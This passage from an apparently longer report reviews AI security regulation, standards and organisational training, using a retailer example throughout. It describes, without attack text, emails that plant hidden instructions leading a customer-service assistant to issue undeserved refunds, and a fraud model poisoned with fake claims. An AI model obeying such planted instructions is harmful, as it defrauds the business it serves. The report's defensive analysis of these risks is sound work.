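| NIST's control overlays for AI | No private company, unless a contract adopts them | Still in preparation |

Article 15, the most direct of these requirements, obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resistant to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

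Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. This amending law came into force six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

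The reason given for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. This is plausible, since a company that must meet a vague duty before any standard exists will probably spend more on lawyers than on engineers. But the delay also removes a deadline that security teams could have cited when asking for money.

Neither of the retailer's models is likely to count as high-risk anyway. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection, and it omits ordinary customer service. A tool that shortlists job applicants would count, but if the retailer bought one, Article 15 would bind the supplier.

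Even that supplier might avoid Article 15 for years. If a system is on the market before the new rules apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that a company may go on selling new copies of the same type without extra certification. A supplier that launched its recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged. It might hesitate to add a stronger defence, in case this counted as a significant change and made all the other obligations apply. The exemption may matter less in practice, because AI products seldom stay the same for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

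Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and the rules for general-purpose models. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without defining how many successful attacks would be too many, so a supplier and a regulator could disagree about whether the same test result complies.

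Article 4 is closer to the problem that Mink and colleagues found, because it concerns what employees know. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support this understanding. The European Parliament and Council argue that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. Article 4 has never specifically required training about attacks on models, so the retailer could probably comply with a course on writing good prompts.

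### Rules for the retailer's supplier

The rules for general-purpose models bind the company that supplies the retailer's language model. They have applied since 2 August 2025, with special arrangements for older models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Every provider of such a model must document it, partly for companies that build on it.

Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have further duties. They must report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. They must also attack their own models and document the results, which the European Commission's *Recital 114* calls adversarial testing. They can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

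These duties help the retailer only indirectly. Protecting the infrastructure mainly makes the model harder to steal or tamper with. The adversarial testing is meant to find large-scale dangers, such as the model helping someone make weapons. A supplier could do this thoroughly without measuring how often its model follows an instruction hidden in a complaint about a late parcel. The documentation is probably more useful, because the retailer can read it before deciding what the assistant is allowed to do.

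The retailer would not normally take on these duties by fine-tuning the model (training it further on the retailer's own data). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model become its provider only in exceptional cases.

### The European standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, fits the retailer's situation better. Its 13 principles run from the design of an AI system to its disposal, and the standard explicitly covers poisoning and prompt injection. Because the retailer both built and runs its assistant, it would count as both a "developer" and a "system operator", and most of the provisions would concern it.

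*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* is a voluntary standard. Its catalogue entry at Estonia's standards body (EVS, 2025) lists no related directive or regulation, so following the standard does not establish that a company complies with the AI Act. A client could still require it in a contract.

The standard directly addresses Mink and colleagues' finding by requiring organisations to include AI security in their training, adapt that training to each role and update it when new threats emerge. A data scientist would learn about poisoning, for example, and a customer-service agent about suspicious claims. But a company can follow the standard without protecting its models well, because many of the most useful steps are only recommendations.

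| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Logs | Record what the system and its users do | Analyse the records for attacks and odd behaviour |
| Outside providers | Investigate a provider before working with it | Ensure that the provider follows the standard |
| Major updates | Provide security updates where possible | Repeat the security tests as for a new model |

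The retailer could meet the logging requirement by storing every conversation and never reading any of them. It can also decide against a defence, because ETSI lets operators consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. This is sensible, since a defence may cost more than it saves, but it means two companies can both follow the standard and have very different protection.

Some provisions would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function, and someone must assess the risk of each permission. The retailer would at least have to consider whether its assistant needs to be able to refund any order or only the sender's own.

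The standard assigns work to organisations but does not specify which employee should do it or how much time that person should get. The retailer itself would still have to settle the disputes between the product manager, the CIO and the CISO.

### NIST guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalogue of security controls that is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for private companies. NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI. It plans five, including one for companies that use a single agent, such as the retailer's assistant, and one for predictive models, such as the retailer's fraud score.

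NIST has made slow progress on its SP 800-53 control overlays for AI systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and planned a public draft of the first overlay for early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. A year later, the newest text on the project's page was still an annotated outline from January 2026, which covered only predictive models. The page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a September 2026 executive order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

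NIST is also preparing a Cyber AI Profile to help organisations decide which AI security risks to deal with first. It took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises a January meeting meant to inform the next draft.

NIST has finished its taxonomy of attacks but not its control overlays, so a retailer that wanted to follow its advice would have to work out many of the controls for itself. Even with finished overlays, each company would decide for itself and could borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to it.

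There is little evidence so far that any of these texts has changed what companies do. Article 15 does not apply yet, EN 304 223 is a year old and the overlays are unfinished. Nobody seems to have compared the defences of companies that follow the European standard with those of similar companies that do not. The UK government's 2025/26 survey cannot show a change either, because its question about AI security was new that year.

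### Microsoft's halt in 2002

Company-wide programmes have a longer history in ordinary software. In early 2002, after worms spread through its products, Microsoft halted work on new Windows features so that developers could take security training and search their code for flaws. It later made the effort permanent as the Security Development Lifecycle, which includes training, threat modelling, automated code analysis and a security review before release.

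Microsoft reported that Windows Vista had 66 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in its first year, 45% fewer than the 119 for its predecessor, Windows XP. It also reported that SQL Server 2005, a database product, had three in its first three years, 91% fewer than the 34 for SQL Server 2000.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the programme, because much else changed between the versions. Developers had newer tools and had rewritten or removed old code. The figures also count only the vulnerabilities that people found and disclosed, so they depend on how hard people looked. If outside researchers had spent half as many hours on Vista as on XP, they might have found about half as many flaws even if the two were equally insecure.

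The result also depends on the starting point. Companies tend to begin security programmes after a bad period, and a better period often follows even without a programme. A worm that attacked SQL Server 2000 in 2003 probably drew researchers' attention to that version. Microsoft also chose which products to report.

A better test would have compared similar products with and without the programme over the same years, and had the same testers attack all of them. The programme probably helped, since a fall from 34 to three is hard to explain by less searching alone. But the figures do not show how much training, better tools and the review before release each contributed.

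The halt gave developers time because managers could not ask them to finish a feature in the same weeks. Managers could still have done so if Microsoft had only sent out a new policy.

### A year with one development team

Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, followed a team that got a security test and training but no such halt. The team's 37 members, in Asia, Europe and North America, worked on a web dashboard for business data at a large software company. Outside consultants spent two months attacking the product and reviewing its code. A month after reporting the results, they gave 23 team members a three-day workshop with hacking exercises.

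The consultants found 56 vulnerabilities and rated 24 of them critical. The team fixed about 77% in the two months after the workshop, compared with 4% before it. The workshop may have prompted these repairs, or they may have fitted the release schedule. The remaining ones took more than four months, and the team eventually resolved almost all of them.

Six to ten months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed 14 team members. Several said they were much more aware of security but could not point to specific changes in how they worked. None considered themselves a security expert or could name one in the team. One answered, "All of us [are responsible], or not?" when asked who was responsible for the product's security.

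Managers wanted the team to reduce the number of open vulnerabilities, and it did. Managers also thought training was enough to make developers consider security in new work. But customers did not ask for security, so it was not on the feature list, and developers got no extra time for it. One developer said that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice".

The workshop's consultant was good at explaining attacks but rarely took part in discussions of how to fix the flaws or organise security work afterwards. Developers therefore left knowing more about what could go wrong than about how to respond.

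*Can Security Become a Routine?* (Poller et al., 2017) reached the same conclusion about what appears to be the same team. Its members dealt with the vulnerabilities as part of stabilising the product and did not change how they developed features. They admitted that change was needed but defended the organisation that hindered it.

This study covered one team, with no similar team for comparison, and only about a third to two fifths of its members answered the questionnaires. But the researchers also read the team's issue tracker, internal wiki and meeting minutes, so they did not have to rely on what people said about themselves. The only lasting change they found in these records was a few general items that one group had added to a checklist, such as considering whether a new feature might have introduced vulnerabilities.

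The same could easily happen at the retailer. A tester finds 12 emails that make the assistant pay undeserved refunds, and the team blocks all 12. Three months later, the team lets the assistant issue gift vouchers, but no tester tries to attack the new tool because the test is over.

### Strong cultures and helpful colleagues

Some organisations make security routine. Haney and colleagues interviewed 21 highly experienced people whose organisations include cryptography in their products for *We make it a big deal in the company* (2018). The interviewees described a strong security culture, deep expertise, careful choice of cryptographic components, and formal, rigorous testing.

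It is unclear whether the culture produced the careful work. Customers of these organisations often buy a product because it is secure, so managers have a commercial reason to pay for testing and hire experts. The team that Türpe and colleagues studied sold a dashboard, and its managers thought customers could not see how secure it was. A retailer that copied a cryptography company's posters and speeches, but still rewarded its product manager only for faster replies, would probably not get the same results. The study also relied on 21 people describing their own organisations, and it had no comparison group with a weak culture.

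Tools can spread without a company-wide programme. Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill interviewed 42 professional developers for *Social Influences on Secure Development Tool Adoption* (2014). They found that whether developers adopted a security tool depended partly on the people around them and on how they heard about it. Some interviewees trusted developers with strong online reputations as much as they trusted their colleagues.

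Participants in Mink and colleagues' study relied on their coworkers in a similar way, which suggests a first step that takes little effort. If the retailer's AI engineer adds the test emails to the tests the whole team runs every night, the others will see them and may reuse them for their own models. They are less likely to copy a filter that the engineer set up alone.

A recommendation can spread a poor defence as easily as a good one. Developers can quickly tell whether a tool is easy to use, but not whether it stops an attacker who knows about the tool. A popular email filter that blocks only old attacks might reach hundreds of companies before anyone tests it properly.

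### Weaknesses that nobody can simply patch

These studies concern ordinary software, where developers can often repair a flaw completely. They correct the faulty code, the tester retries the attack, and the team closes the ticket. This process suited managers who wanted the number of open vulnerabilities to fall.

A language model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is harder to handle as a ticket, because a fix may reduce the problem without removing it. Suppose the supplier retrains its model and the share of malicious emails that work falls from 8% to 2%. The retailer is safer but still vulnerable. If managers reward teams for closing tickets, someone will probably close this one, and the company will stop tracking the remaining 2%.

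Cryptography is easier to test than machine learning. For a given key and message, a standard encryption method must produce one exact result, which developers can compare with published answers. Machine-learning developers have no comparable list of every way a customer might word a malicious email.

If none of 200 malicious emails produces a refund, the true success rate for emails of that kind could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The retailer would need to test about 3,000 emails without a success to lower this limit to 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that real attackers write emails like the ones in the test, when they have good reason to write different ones.

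ETSI partly accounts for this in its standard, warning that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place. Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and have contingency plans for when they cannot provide an update. The retailer could plan to switch off the refund tool and have staff pay refunds by hand until the supplier has a better model.

Documents can also help defend a model. Suppose a fraudster has poisoned the retailer's fraud model with small claims for goods delivered to parcel lockers. The data scientist can't fix the model by correcting a line of code, but can remove the suspicious claims and retrain it if the data engineer has recorded where each training example came from and when. Without those records, the retailer might have to discard months of good data along with the bad. ETSI requires similar records for training data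 from public sources, because developers usually discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

Much of the retailer's system is still ordinary software, and the older lessons apply to that part almost unchanged. The code that checks for a manager's approval should refuse every large refund that lacks it, however cleverly the customer words the email. A tester can check whether the code does this, and an engineer can fix it if necessary.

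The lesson from the team that Türpe and colleagues studied probably applies more strongly to machine learning than to ordinary software. A repaired line of code usually stays repaired, so even a single test brings some lasting benefit, but a test of a model may mean very little after the next update or retraining. The payment company's clause would therefore do more good if it required a new test after every change to the model or its tools, and specified the test result at which the retailer must switch off refunds.
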